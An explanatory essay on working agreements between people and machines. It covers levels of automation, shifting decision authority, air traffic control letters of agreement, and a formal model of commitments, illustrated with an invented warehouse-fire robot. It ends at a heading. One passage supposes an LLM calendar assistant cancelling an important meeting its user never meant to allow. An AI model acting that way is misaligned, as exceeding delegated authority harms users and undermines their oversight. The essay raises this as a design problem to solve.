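# Working agreements between people and machines: how to compute them, learn them together and decide how flexible they should be

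## Human-machine teams and the question of who decides

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine working toward a shared goal. The machine may be a robot, a drone, an autopilot or software that acts through other programs. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the same minimum for teams of people and AI systems. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions that separate teamwork from ordinary tool use. The activities of the two sides must depend on each other, and the machine must be able to act with some independence, including starting things unprompted. Members usually have roles, such as supervisor, performer or supporter. One of the paper's examples is a fire crew with a remotely steered robot that explores buildings and puts out fires, where one side navigates and the other extinguishes.

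A human-machine team needs some understanding of who does what, who may decide, and when that changes. When the members make this understanding explicit, it becomes a working agreement. The question of who may decide causes most of the trouble, and a few distinctions help explain why.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

A person or machine has the ability to do a job if it can perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Ability depends on resources as well as skill, so an excellent driver with a tenth of a second to react does not have the ability to avoid a crash. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or take an action. Responsibility is a duty that someone accepts beforehand and has to answer for afterwards. When a machine does the work, responsibility falls on the people who created it, chiefly its developers, and on the people who use it.

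A sensible rule for designers is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. This rule is easy to break without noticing. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on dividing work between people and computers, describes an aircraft that loses an engine while accelerating down the runway. The pilot should abort the takeoff below a critical speed, V1, and otherwise continue, get airborne and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The pilot must also interpret the message "Engine failure", which calls for stopping or continuing depending on whether the aircraft has reached V1. The pilot has full authority over this decision throughout,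 but in the last moments before V1 may no longer have the ability to make it well.

Engineers use levels of automation to describe how much of a task they have handed over to a machine. The usual scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Inagaki puts the line that matters for authority between levels 5 and 6, because up to level 5 the computer cannot carry out an action without the person's approval.

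Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it are separate functions, so one system can automate each to a different level. A committee of the US National Research Council that considered new air traffic control systems concluded that computers could do most of the gathering and analysis but that human controllers should make the decisions. The best level also depends on the goal. Inagaki reports a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant in which level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

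### Why a fixed division of work failed

At first, designers decided how to divide work between people and machines while designing the system. The best-known aid was a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. It gave people's strengths as detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines' strengths as speed, force, repetition, deduction and doing many things at once. Designers used it to assign each function to whichever was better at it. Other designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, or assigned each function to whichever was cheaper. With all these methods, the assignments stayed fixed once the system was in use.

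Critics complained that the Fitts list was too general and contained no numbers. A deeper problem was that neither side's advantage holds on every occasion. People get tired, and may fail under time pressure at a task they can do at an easy pace. Most artificial agents can do their task without help in some circumstances, but in others they perform worse or malfunction, as van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) note in *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*. A designer who permanently assigns the task to the machine has to accept the cases where it does badly, and one who permanently assigns it to the person can't use the machine even when conditions suit it.

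On an airliner, the division of work between pilots and automation changes during the flight. Pilots usually handle both horizontal and vertical navigation during takeoff. In the climb they may hand vertical navigation to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take one of them back. If a designer had to fix the division for the whole flight, there would be four options, from all manual to all automatic, and Inagaki observes that none of them is practical.

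The alternative came out of a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974, which applied artificial intelligence to cockpit automation. The investigators were mainly trying to get the technology to work when they came across situations in which pilot and computer each chose a reasonable course of action but the two conflicted. William Rouse, who worked on the idea from the start, later recalled that frustration with the lists led to the question of why a task should belong strictly to one performer when, in many situations, either could do it acceptably. The answer was dynamic allocation, in which control of a function moves between person and machine during the work.

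Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a team that shifts between several working relationships as the situation demands. Members may work in parallel, each organising their own tasks. In management by exception, a machine works alone until it needs help or a colleague notices a breakdown. A machine that is still in training needs constant feedback. If a machine can carry out a task but can't work out which one comes next, a person has to assign tasks one at a time.

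### Who may change the division

When work can be reassigned between people and machines, someone needs the right to reassign it, which is separate from the right to do the work. For example, a driver who has handed the steering to the car may keep the right to take it back, while the car has no right to take the steering uninvited.

The computer could easily reallocate functions by rule. A function might pass to the automation when a certain event occurs, or return to the operator when the operator's workload falls below a set value. The second kind of rule requires measuring the operator's workload. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) developed methods for classifying mental workload from physiological and behavioural data, so that a machine can detect when the operator is in difficulty. The operator and the machine then monitor each other.

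Inagaki gives two reasons for hesitating to let a computer reallocate tasks. First, computers fail, so the operator may have to monitor the computer, which adds to the workload that reallocation was meant to reduce. Second, the principle of human-centred automation reserves the final decision for the person. Rouse had a good reply, which was that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it, and that someone with time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage without one. The experiments that Inagaki reviews do not settle the question. In one, tired participants became less likely to switch on automation that they should have been using. In another, performance was slightly worse when the computer did the switching.

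Inagaki built a probabilistic model of the aborted takeoff and compared the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer does. In the model, the pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation. A later experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving the authority did. This is a strong argument against always giving either party the final say, although few decisions have a threshold as clear as V1. Some combat aircraft already divide authority in a similar way. Their collision-avoidance system warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

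Moving authority between person and machine has its own dangers, and the standard example is the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya. The pilot accidentally put the autopilot into go-around mode, which made the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot knew the mode was on but did not cancel it correctly, and tried to land. Each time the pilot pushed downwards, the control software responded with a stronger command upwards, so both were controlling the aircraft at once, in opposite directions.

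### A warehouse fire and a full diary

A simple invented example can illustrate the rest of the subject. A fire officer, an operator and a ground robot are searching a smoke-filled warehouse for people. The officer commands the search and decides which rooms the robot enters. The operator watches the robot's camera feed and directs it by radio. The robot can drive along a corridor by itself, measure temperature and detect a warm body, though detection becomes less reliable as the smoke thickens. At the entrance to each room the robot stops, the operator passes on its readings, and the officer says yes or no. The officer also considers things the robot has no data about, such as where the crews are and whether that part of the roof is sound.

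Then the radio link fails behind concrete walls and steel racking. The officer still has the authority to send the robot in but can no longer use it. The robot can turn back, wait in the doorway or enter. A trapped person may die while it waits, but if it enters, the crew may lose it or its wreck may block a passage that firefighters need. The team might agree beforehand that authority to enter passes to the robot if the link stays down for a set time and the doorway is below a set temperature, and returns to the officer when the link is restored.

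The team has to settle this in advance, as the scale of automation shows. While the radio works, room entry runs at level 5, where the officer approves each move. The officer could relax it to level 6 and keep only a veto, but both levels require a working link. When the link is down, the robot either stays out or goes in and reports later, and nobody can negotiate a compromise on the spot. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) separates authority that a team allocates while it is working from limits on authority that are part of the team's structure. It identifies failures as the time when those boundaries matter most, because control then changes hands under time and safety pressure.

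Van Diggelen and colleagues analyse two military scenarios that resemble the warehouse. In the first, a soldier and an unmanned ground vehicle search houses together, where risk is high and each depends heavily on the other. The soldier needs to know, for example, when the vehicle assesses a situation less well than usual. In the second, a naval crew hunts mines with a swarm of underwater vehicles. The crew has plenty of time to prepare but very little communication once the vehicles are at work, so its agreements have to allow for surprises that the vehicles may meet alone. Neither scenario has been tested in a trial, but the reasoning is hard to fault: a team that can communicate less during the job has to agree on more beforehand.

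The same question now comes up in offices. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe a personal assistant built on a large language model, with access to its user's calendar and email. The user asks it to organise a busy week. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. An assistant that asks for confirmation at every step is of little use, while one that asks too seldom will eventually do something the user never meant to allow. The problem arises even though the user and the assistant can still communicate, because the user has never said which decisions the assistant may make alone.

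Mirsky and colleagues count poorly managed authority and commitments among five main problems of current human-agent systems. A commitment is something one party owes another, such as finishing a subtask. People now give agents long workflows, and they specify the result they want far more clearly than what the agent is authorized to do. A user may be happy for an agent to gather information but still expect to make the important decisions. Full autonomy and human approval are too coarse as the only options. The agent's software has to choose among acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and handing over control, and it has to allow for a person who answers late and for actions already under way.

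The same gap exists between agents. Common protocols let agents and tools exchange messages, but they do not establish who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments the parties share, or how the plan should change when one of them cannot deliver. Putting a person in the loop is not enough either, because repeated requests for approval wear people out, and escalating a problem achieves little if the person who receives it, much like the pilot near V1, lacks the time, context or expertise to deal with it.

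Mirsky and colleagues propose borrowing from older research on shared autonomy, which has explicit rules for weighing the quality of a decision against the delay and effort of getting it from someone else. They want users to be able to limit an agent's resources, tools and scope without specifying every action. They also want the software that coordinates agents to record outstanding commitments alongside the state of the task, so that after a failure the parties coordinate instead of the software just calling the model again. These proposals are a research agenda, and the paper does not test them on present-day agents. Mirsky and colleagues warn that rules that work in a formal model may fail when the software misinterprets an instruction or a tool has unexpected effects.

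The fire crew and the owner of the diary both need a way to compute and establish an agreement. Somebody must turn "go in if the radio is dead" into terms that software can execute, get everyone to accept them, and calculate how long the robot should wait before authority shifts. Much of what the terms depend on, such as how well this robot's sensors work in this kind of smoke, becomes known only in use, so people and machines may have to learn the terms together. People also need to know when to expect authority to shift, or the officer may send a crew into a room that the robot has already entered. Researchers disagree about whether a team should fix the terms before the job or leave room to adjust them during it, and whether the person or the machine should do the adjusting.

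## What a working agreement is

In 2017, researchers at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego wrote up the working agreement as a design pattern, a short description of a recurring problem and a solution that designers can reuse. Design patterns come from the architect Christopher Alexander, who recommended, for example, a raised walk where fast cars overwhelm pedestrians. Programmers took up the format in the 1990s. The Navy researchers thought it would also suit teams of people and machines, where the same problems recur but no single design fits every case.

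In their account, a working agreement can divide the tasks and set when the division changes. It can also restrict the methods a machine uses or bar it from a task altogether. For instance, an agreement could forbid the automation from releasing weapons except under stated conditions.

### The problem and what the solution needs

People and machines that work together each act on a model of what the other will do, and accidents happen when the model is wrong. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after its GPS receiver lost its signal as the ship left harbour. The automated navigation carried on silently, and the crew did not find out which navigation mode was active or whether the position was valid.

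The risk grows when the division of work changes during the job, because people then have to remember who is doing what. An agreement that everyone can see gives them less to remember. It also lets them negotiate at a quieter time, whereas many adaptive systems step in only once the operator is overloaded. For example, a driver in heavy traffic can't safely study a detour proposed by the car's navigation system. Before leaving, though, the driver could decide that the system may switch between motorways whenever that saves five minutes, but must ask before using side streets and should suggest them only if they save ten.

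The pattern applies wherever two parties have to cooperate but make decisions in different ways, as a person and a planning program do. Designers first have to break the work into goals and tasks that both the person and the software can recognise. They also need to model what the automation can and can't do, and which events should shift responsibility. In the warehouse fire, the model of the robot's abilities would cover how well it detects a warm body in smoke, and the triggers would be the dead radio link and the temperature of the doorway. When responsibility shifts, the system has to update displays, task order and deadlines, or people will keep working from the old division of responsibility.

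The Navy researchers were developing such a system in their IMPACT project, which aimed to let a few people control several teams of unmanned vehicles. A prototype program called the Task Manager monitored a chat stream, recognised when messages required a new task, and assigned it to a person, a software assistant or both. Working agreements determined how much authority the Task Manager had to assign tasks, and operators could change its assignments by hand.

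They suggested judging whether an agreement works by measuring the quality and quantity of the team's completed work. They also believed that agreements would increase trust by making the machine more predictable, but they had not yet tested this. A team's output can improve for many reasons, so it is only a rough measure of whether the agreement works. A more direct check would be to stop the work at random moments, ask people what the machine will do next, and compare their answers with what it does.

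An agreement covers only situations that somebody foresaw, which is its main limit. The Navy researchers did not expect agreements to solve the unforeseen problems that complex systems create. They also expected the consequences to differ between fields, and they knew only of agreements between a person and a single machine. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) extended the idea to a firefighter, a team leader and an AI agent dealing with a leak of hazardous substances. These agreements settled whom the agent should notify, in what form, and whether a robot should take over a task. Eleven specialists in human-agent teaming and thirteen professional firefighters contributed. Leijnse concluded that such agreements would probably improve team performance, based on participants' ratings of a design rather than a crew's performance at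 an incident.

### Letters of agreement in air traffic control

The model for working agreements is the letter of agreement between air traffic control units. Each unit handles its own block of airspace, and aircraft cross from one block to the next. A unit can't order its neighbour to deliver traffic in a certain way unless it is in charge of that neighbour. Some neighbouring units are even in different countries, such as the Los Angeles control centre and the Tijuana approach control unit, which concluded a letter in 1990.

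In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates letters of agreement. Under the FAA's *Letters of Agreement (LOA)*, an air traffic manager should negotiate one to clarify responsibilities when the work requires the "cooperation and concurrence" of another person, facility or organisation. A letter can define how the parties coordinate and standardise their methods. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), it can also delegate responsibility for an air traffic control service. According to *Letters of Agreement between ATS Units*, a US letter has a subject, purpose, scope, responsibilities and procedures, with attachments such as charts. American facilities write a separate short letter for each matter, while Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses fewer but longer documents.

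Suppose a letter of agreement between two air traffic control centres requires jets bound for a certain airport to cross the boundary at 11,000 feet, and allows the receiving controller to turn them as soon as they make radio contact. The controllers then don't need to telephone each other about every flight. Each can plan on what the other will do, and an aircraft at the wrong height is an early sign of trouble. A working agreement offers the same benefit to a person and a machine, but an important difference is that a control centre can decline to sign.

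### The unspoken agreement underneath

Most cooperation between people rests on a less formal agreement. In 2004, a group of teamwork researchers called it the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together and prevent breakdowns in coordination. People who enter it commit to putting some of their own short-term aims aside, correcting misunderstandings when they notice them, and giving a signal before they drop out. They have to keep renewing the compact, which they do in conversation by taking turns and checking that they have understood each other. On the road, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving.

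The compact is one of four requirements for joint activity. The parties must also be able to predict and direct one another, and they must maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

A working agreement makes a small part of the Basic Compact explicit, and when one party is a machine, the part left unspoken can cause accidents. For example, when ice on a wing makes an aircraft pull to one side, the autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing. As the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. A human copilot would probably have mentioned the problem much earlier. An autopilot can do this only if a designer specifies when it should warn the crew that it is having difficulty compensating, and fixed alarm thresholds tend to trigger warnings too early or too late.

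### Commands, policies, procedures, permissions and levels

Several other kinds of rules and instructions govern what a machine does, and the warehouse robot could be subject to all of them at once.

When the officer tells the robot to enter the next room, that is a command. It applies to one occasion and needs nobody's consent. A working agreement covers a class of future occasions and also affects what the people do. If the team has agreed that the robot may enter rooms when the link is down, the officer has to plan the crews' movements accordingly. A command can also displace an agreement. IMPACT's designers included an "ultimate override" that let the operator take full control and set any working agreement aside. They wanted it for cases where people are legally responsible or where the machine's models are known to be inadequate. While the override lasted, however, the team had no shared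 understanding of how to divide the work.

A working agreement holds only between particular parties, while a policy binds every member of a class, whether or not they helped make it. The fire service might also have a policy that none of its robots may enter a room above a certain temperature. Software engineers use the word "policy" in much the same way, for rules that regulate a program's behaviour without changing its code or requiring its cooperation. If an agent performs badly, an administrator can tighten the policy at once.

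A procedure is a method for carrying out a task, whoever does it. Procedures and agreements often overlap, and the FAA requires facilities to put procedures that they apply jointly into a letter of agreement. They can also conflict. Under the FAA's *General Control*, controllers must follow the standard procedures unless, among other exceptions, a letter of agreement prescribes different ones. A similar case from firefighting came up in one of Leijnse's discussions with experts. An agreement with the team leader could specify when a firefighter may depart from procedure to save a victim, even though the AI agent is warning of gas in the building.

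Permission settings determine what software can access. An assistant with permission to edit a calendar can cancel any meeting in it, however important, and the setting does not oblige the assistant to do anything. Leijnse treats agreements as a way to set out obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A permission may therefore be one term of an agreement, but it does not cover what the parties owe each other.

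A working agreement specifies when a level of automation applies and who may change it, which the level alone does not. In the warehouse, the agreement specifies under what conditions the officer stops approving each move, what replaces that approval, and when the officer gets authority back. An agreement may also combine levels. For an uncrewed naval vessel, designers chose different levels for different steps of one decision cycle.

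### Hard cases

A working agreement has to be an explicit understanding between team members, and it is hard to tell whether some common arrangements qualify.

A default setting becomes part of a working agreement only once the user knows about it and chooses to keep it. For example, many cameras can focus automatically on the closest object or on faces. If one of these is the default and the photographer has never seen the setting, the photographer has no agreement with the camera. The designers made the rule explicit, but they chose it on the photographer's behalf. Similarly, people who have never seen their assistant's default rules for moving meetings have no agreement with it, even if the rules appear in the documentation.

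Rules that the machine cannot refuse are harder to classify. If an agreement required the power to refuse, IMPACT's agreements would not qualify, because the users set them to express their own preferences and the Task Manager had no say. The definition requires only an understanding, which can exist without a right of refusal. But an understanding has to give both sides something to rely on. If the officer can rewrite the robot's rule at any moment without telling anyone, the operator and the crew can't plan around it, and "setting" is a better word than "agreement". A promise from the officer to announce any change would let them plan. The robot should also be able to report that it cannot carry out a term, for example because its temperature sensor has failed.

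A working agreement must be explicit, so a habit that both sides follow but have never stated does not count as one, though it can still be valuable. Durfee, Thakur and Goldweber (2021) ran simulations in which an unmanned ground vehicle and its human teammates had to respond quickly to a sudden change in the situation. A vehicle that ignores its teammates is fast but dangerous, and one that infers their plans is safer but slow, so the researchers instead constrained the vehicle according to patterns in the teammates' behaviour. They identified conditions that make this approach particularly effective, and argued that teams should create those conditions deliberately. A team that does so is close to having an agreement. Until it has one, the people may not realise that the vehicle depends on their habit, and so have no reason to warn it before they break it.

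### Can a machine agree to anything?

Some people object to the word "agreement" itself. Their argument has five premises:

1. To agree to something is to take on an obligation, which is more than behaving as the terms describe.
2. Nobody can take on an obligation by agreement without the power to refuse.
3. Nobody has such an obligation unless others can hold them to account for breaking it.
4. A machine cannot refuse the terms that its designers and operators give it.
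5. Nobody can hold a machine to account. People can switch it off or alter it, but the responsibility stays with its developers and users.

It follows that machines never agree to anything, and that a "working agreement" is a configuration with a friendlier name.

The first three premises are plausible for people. We don't usually hold someone to a promise made at gunpoint, and a letter of agreement requires both facilities to agree. The fourth is easier to dispute. Software can reject terms it can't meet, and today's language-model assistants decline some user requests. Under the Basic Compact, agents should signal when they are unable or unwilling to take part. A defender of the objection can reply that developers decided what the machine would decline, so the refusal is really theirs. That reply is weakened by the fact that upbringing also shapes what people refuse.

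Accountability is a more serious difficulty. US Air Force fighter pilots interviewed about flying with an autonomous wingman raised concerns about who would be accountable for it. One possible answer is that the real parties to an agreement are people. In the warehouse, these would be the officer, the operator and the robot's manufacturer, and the robot would only be a means for one of them to keep the agreement. This solves the accountability problem but concedes the objection, since the robot no longer agrees to anything.

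A better reply is to accept that machines don't agree in the full sense, but keep the term for a useful structure that specifies who acts, under which conditions, and what the others may count on. Programmers already speak of a "contract" between two pieces of code, in which one guarantees certain results if the other supplies valid inputs, without implying that the code has moral standing. The benefits that the Navy researchers had in mind come from people being able to see what the machine will do, which doesn't require it to have obligations. Even the researchers behind the Basic Compact thought that no automation existing or in prospect in 2004 could fully enter into one. They imagined future agents as limited team members, like a young child or a novice who takes everything literally. Language models have since made machines much less literal-minded, but machines still aren't accountable.

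Sceptics answer that most users are not programmers, and that words like "partner" and "team" create expectations. *What, Why and When*, a review of military human-machine teams, calls the word "team" problematic because it usually means people who share a goal, feel solidarity with one another and try to surpass themselves. The review treats this as urgent because the term is influencing research programmes and budgets. A soldier who hears that a robot has "agreed" to wait may expect it to notice when waiting has become pointless, as a human colleague would. The fighter pilots seemed to want the autonomous wingman to think and respond like a human. The interviewers doubted that this was the right approach and recommended building the relationship around the different strengths of pilot and machine. Sceptics worry about expectations like the pilots', although the interviews don't show that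 vocabulary caused them.

Teams can deal with much of this worry without settling the philosophical question. They can record who is responsible for the machine's part of each agreement, and what a human colleague would do that the machine will not. For example, the crew in the warehouse needs to know that once the set time has passed and the doorway is cool enough, the robot will go in even if the roof above it is visibly giving way.

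## Writing an agreement that a machine can follow

A firefighter who hears "go in if the radio is dead" easily fills in the rest, but a robot's software must have it spelled out, including who owes what to whom, which event triggers the duty, and when the duty ends. The usual format for these details comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently but have to rely on one another.

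### Commitments between programs

Computers that share a database make commitments of a sort, such as to record the same transaction, but designers hard-wire these and nobody can revoke them. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) proposed the social commitment, which is closer to a human promise. The word "social" distinguishes it from an agent's private determination to carry out a plan.

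Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Agent x, the debtor, owes something to agent y, the creditor. The discharge condition, p, has to come true for x to have kept the commitment. G is the context group, whose norms apply and to which the parties can take a dispute.

Later work usually makes the condition for the duty explicit and writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). If the antecedent becomes true, the debtor must bring about the consequent. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009), for example, a bookseller commits to delivering a book to a customer, Alice, if she pays $12.

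Agents can do six things with a commitment. They can create it, or discharge it by making the condition true. The debtor can cancel it. The creditor or the context group can release the debtor, which counts as neither success nor failure. Delegation gives the commitment a new debtor, for example when a robot with a fuller battery takes over, and assignment gives it a new creditor, such as a relief officer.

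Singh considered the terms for revoking a commitment as important as the terms for satisfying it. A debtor that can never cancel may be stuck with a promise that no longer makes sense, but most useful rules don't let it cancel at will. For example, a rule might let a debtor cancel a commitment only if some other commitment has already failed.

Singh also wanted the facts to decide whether a debtor has kept a commitment, whatever either agent believes. An agent could keep a commitment to "making the sky appear green to the creditor" while breaking a commitment to "making the sky green", and this difference matters for a robot with a bad radio.

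### The six parts of a working agreement

Singh's scheme was meant for software agents in general. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, looked for the smallest set of concepts that would work for teams of people and robots in disaster response. They settled on six: creditor, debtor, antecedent, consequent, lifespan and acceptance. The lifespan determines when the agreement stops applying, and an agreement without one applies indefinitely. Acceptance records whether the parties have agreed to the terms.

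Requiring acceptance is the main difference from Singh, who thought that a debtor could become committed alone. On that view, a professor who mails a student an offer of a research assistantship is committed once the letter is in the post, even though the student doesn't know about it yet. That may be right for promises, but it wouldn't work for a fire crew, because an officer can't plan around a rule they don't know about yet.

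The consequent contains an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. An obligation requires the debtor to do something or bring about some state of affairs, a prohibition forbids this, and a permission allows it without requiring it. In examples from van Diggelen and colleagues, a ground vehicle is obliged to notify a human worker when it detects a potentially hostile target, and a drone is prohibited from flying over a village. Deontic logic, the formal study of these notions, defines them in terms of one another. A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, and in the simplest systems an act is permitted if it is not prohibited.

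When authority to enter a room passes to the robot, the robot gains a permission. A permission alone tells the officer little, because the robot keeps to it whether it goes in or stays out. If the officer wants to count on the robot being inside, the agreement needs an obligation. With invented numbers, the warehouse rule might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The robot |
| Creditor | The officer |
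| Antecedent | The radio link has been down for 60 seconds, and the doorway in front of the robot is below 100 °C |
| Consequent | Obligation to cross the doorway within 20 seconds |
| Lifespan | Until the officer ends the search |
| Acceptance | Officer: yes. Robot: yes |

A companion agreement prohibits the robot from entering any room without the officer's approval while the link works.

The rule has to work as a template, because the warehouse has many rooms and the link may fail more than once. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013) point out that earlier formal treatments handled such repetition badly because they represented each commitment as a single fixed statement. Their version contains variables, so a customer can have separate commitments for separate orders. Without something similar, a robot that had entered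 one storeroom might count as having met its commitment for the next.

### From proposal to satisfaction or breach

An agreement starts as a proposal, which the other party accepts or rejects. Once accepted, it lies dormant until the antecedent comes true and makes it active. If the debtor then brings about the consequent before the deadline, the agreement is satisfied. Otherwise it is violated. The parties can generally cancel the agreement unless an overarching rule prevents them.

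Meneguzzi and colleagues add some finer distinctions. The parties can suspend a commitment and reactivate it later, and a commitment expires if its antecedent fails. If the debtor cancels before the antecedent holds, the commitment simply ends. If it cancels afterwards, that counts as a violation. (These researchers call a commitment "active" from its creation and "detached" once the antecedent holds, so the same word can mean different stages in different papers.)

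Suppose both parties accepted the rule before the search, and the robot is standing at a storeroom doorway when the link fails at 14:02:00. The robot measures 70 °C and starts counting. At 14:03:00 both parts of the antecedent are true and the agreement becomes active. The robot crosses the doorway at 14:03:12, eight seconds before the deadline, which satisfies the agreement. The consequent only requires the robot to enter, so the agreement would be satisfied even if the robot then stopped inside the door and did nothing. An officer who wants the robot to search the storeroom has to add that requirement to the consequent.

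Suppose that everything is the same until 14:03:00, but the robot catches a wheel on a fire hose and is still outside at 14:03:20. The agreement is violated, though nobody is obviously at fault. If the doorway temperature had been 130 °C, the agreement would never have become active, and the robot could have waited without violating it. If the robot's software had cancelled at 14:02:40 because of a failing battery, there would have been no violation, but the same cancellation at 14:03:05 would have been one.

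The rule needs the 20-second deadline because, without one, a robot waiting outside the door could still go in later and so would not yet have broken the rule. The six concepts include no separate place for a deadline. The lifespan governs how long the rule applies, not how quickly the robot must act, so the deadline has to go into the consequent. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, gives the example of a buyer who violates a commitment by receiving the goods and never paying, but during a fire it is hard to observe that a robot will never go in.

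The rule also doesn't determine what should happen after a violation. The team could write another agreement with the violation as its antecedent, obliging the robot to back away from the doorway so that it doesn't block the crew. Commitments can also nest. In one of Singh's examples, a seller commits that once the buyer pays, a shipper will be committed to delivering the goods. Similarly, the first robot's failure could commit a second robot to the room.

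### What counts as a lost link

The table's condition "the radio link has been down for 60 seconds" is less precise than it looks. Somebody has to decide whether the link counts as down when the robot can receive commands but can't send video, or when the operator can reach the robot but not the officer, who is the only one allowed to approve an entry. They also have to decide whether the count restarts if the link comes back for two seconds and drops again.

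Even people watching a screen may not know that a robot has dropped out. Kruijff-Korbayová and others built such a system in TRADR, the European project on disaster-response robots in which Mioch and colleagues tested their framework. According to *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018), users complained that the display did not distinguish robots that were taking part from those that had lost their connection. The developers then added an indicator of whether each robot was online.

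Singh's point about the green sky applies to the robot's receiver. Suppose a faulty receiver makes the robot register a dead link while the operator's radio is working. If the antecedent refers to the link itself, the robot breaks the companion agreement by driving in, but if it refers to what the robot's software registers, the robot has acted correctly. The TRADR framework tracks who has accepted an agreement but leaves testing the antecedent to the program that carries out the debtor's side. A robot built this way would act on its own reading, so the accurate wording is "the robot has received no signal for 60 seconds".

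Two parties can also disagree about whether a commitment is in force even when neither has made a mistake. In Chopra and Singh's example, the bookseller cancels his offer while Alice's payment is on its way. Alice concludes that he owes her a book, while he concludes that she paid too late. Chopra and Singh reject requiring each side to acknowledge every change as a remedy, because a debtor would then need the creditor's approval to cancel.

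Chopra and Singh's own solution has the parties notify each other and settle priorities in advance. A creditor who learns that the antecedent has come true must tell the debtor, and a debtor who has delivered must tell the creditor. The parties also decide beforehand which takes priority if a cancellation and a trigger cross in transit. Neither rule is better in general, but both sides must use the same one. Chopra and Singh prove that, with a few further rules about repeated offers and rejections, the parties eventually agree on what is in force.

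The proof is less help in a warehouse, because it compares the parties only once each has sent the notifications it owes, and a robot behind a concrete wall can't get one through. If the officer radios "stay out, the roof is going" at 14:02:01, the robot never receives the message and drives in a minute later. The officer should assume that any change the robot has not confirmed did not reach it. Requiring confirmation makes sense before sending in a crew, even if it may be a poor condition for cancelling a commitment.

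### When agreements collide

Suppose the robot also has an agreement with the operator to drive back to the last place with good reception if the link stays down for 60 seconds. At 14:03:00 both agreements become active, and the robot will violate one of them whatever it does.

Singh recognised that handling such conflicts might require modelling the strength of each commitment, but did not do so in the 1999 paper. In that paper, the creditor or the context group can resolve a conflict by releasing the debtor from one of the commitments. If the conflict comes from an agent's roles, as when a manager's son is on the manager's staff, the agent may have to give up a role.

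Van Diggelen and colleagues want the machine to raise the problem. In their example, a commander orders a drone back to the command post while it is still carrying out an earlier order to photograph an area. If the drone can't tell whether to finish the photograph first or leave immediately, it should discuss this with the commander. It should also point out if its battery is too low for the trip, and propose an alternative if the route would expose it to hostile fire. This is sensible when the drone has somebody to talk to, but the warehouse rule applies only when the robot doesn't, so the team has to rank the agreements before work starts.

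Software can find some of the conflicts in advance by searching for pairs of agreements where one requires what the other forbids under conditions that can hold at the same time. But it would miss the clash between entering the storeroom and driving back unless somebody had also specified that the robot can't be in two places at once.

A conflict can also arise when the facts change. Chopra and Singh restrict their basic statements to ones that stay true for good, such as "the payment has been made", but "the link is down" can stop being true. If the link returns at 14:03:10, the robot already has a duty to enter by 14:03:20, but the companion agreement again prohibits entry without the officer's approval. The team could solve this by adding "if the link is still down" to the consequent, but only if somebody foresees the problem.

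### Agreements among more than two parties

The warehouse table names one debtor and one creditor, but the rule also affects the operator and the crew. The TRADR framework already allowed several debtors and several creditors, as long as nobody was both in the same agreement. Leijnse brought back Singh's context group so that an agreement could also take account of people it affects who are not parties to it.

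Leijnse's example is a team made up of a leader, four firefighters and an intelligent system. In a sub-team agreement, the system has an obligation to one firefighter and the leader to notify them both if that firefighter is in danger. It has no obligation to the other three firefighters. The agreement's status records separately whether each party accepts, and if either the firefighter or the leader declines, they have to revise the terms. In a general team agreement, the system has an obligation to the leader to notify anyone in the group who is in danger. The firefighters then benefit from the agreement without being asked to accept it.

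In the warehouse, the robot would be the debtor, the officer and the operator would be the creditors, and the crew would belong to the context group. Including the crew in the agreement helps a designer see that the robot's entry affects people who have not accepted the rule and may not have heard of it.

The extension leaves some points unresolved. Leijnse's explanation of the general agreement makes the leader the creditor, but the accompanying formula makes the whole group the creditor. This matters because a creditor can release the debtor under Singh's rules. The definition also leaves unclear whether one of several debtors can discharge the duty for all. The version with a context group follows Singh in using a single proposition, whereas the simpler version has an antecedent, a consequent and a lifespan. A designer who needs all of these has to combine the two versions. Leijnse's simulation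 of the fire team used fixed rules instead of the formal model, so we still don't know whether the model produces the right behaviour.

### Connecting words to the program

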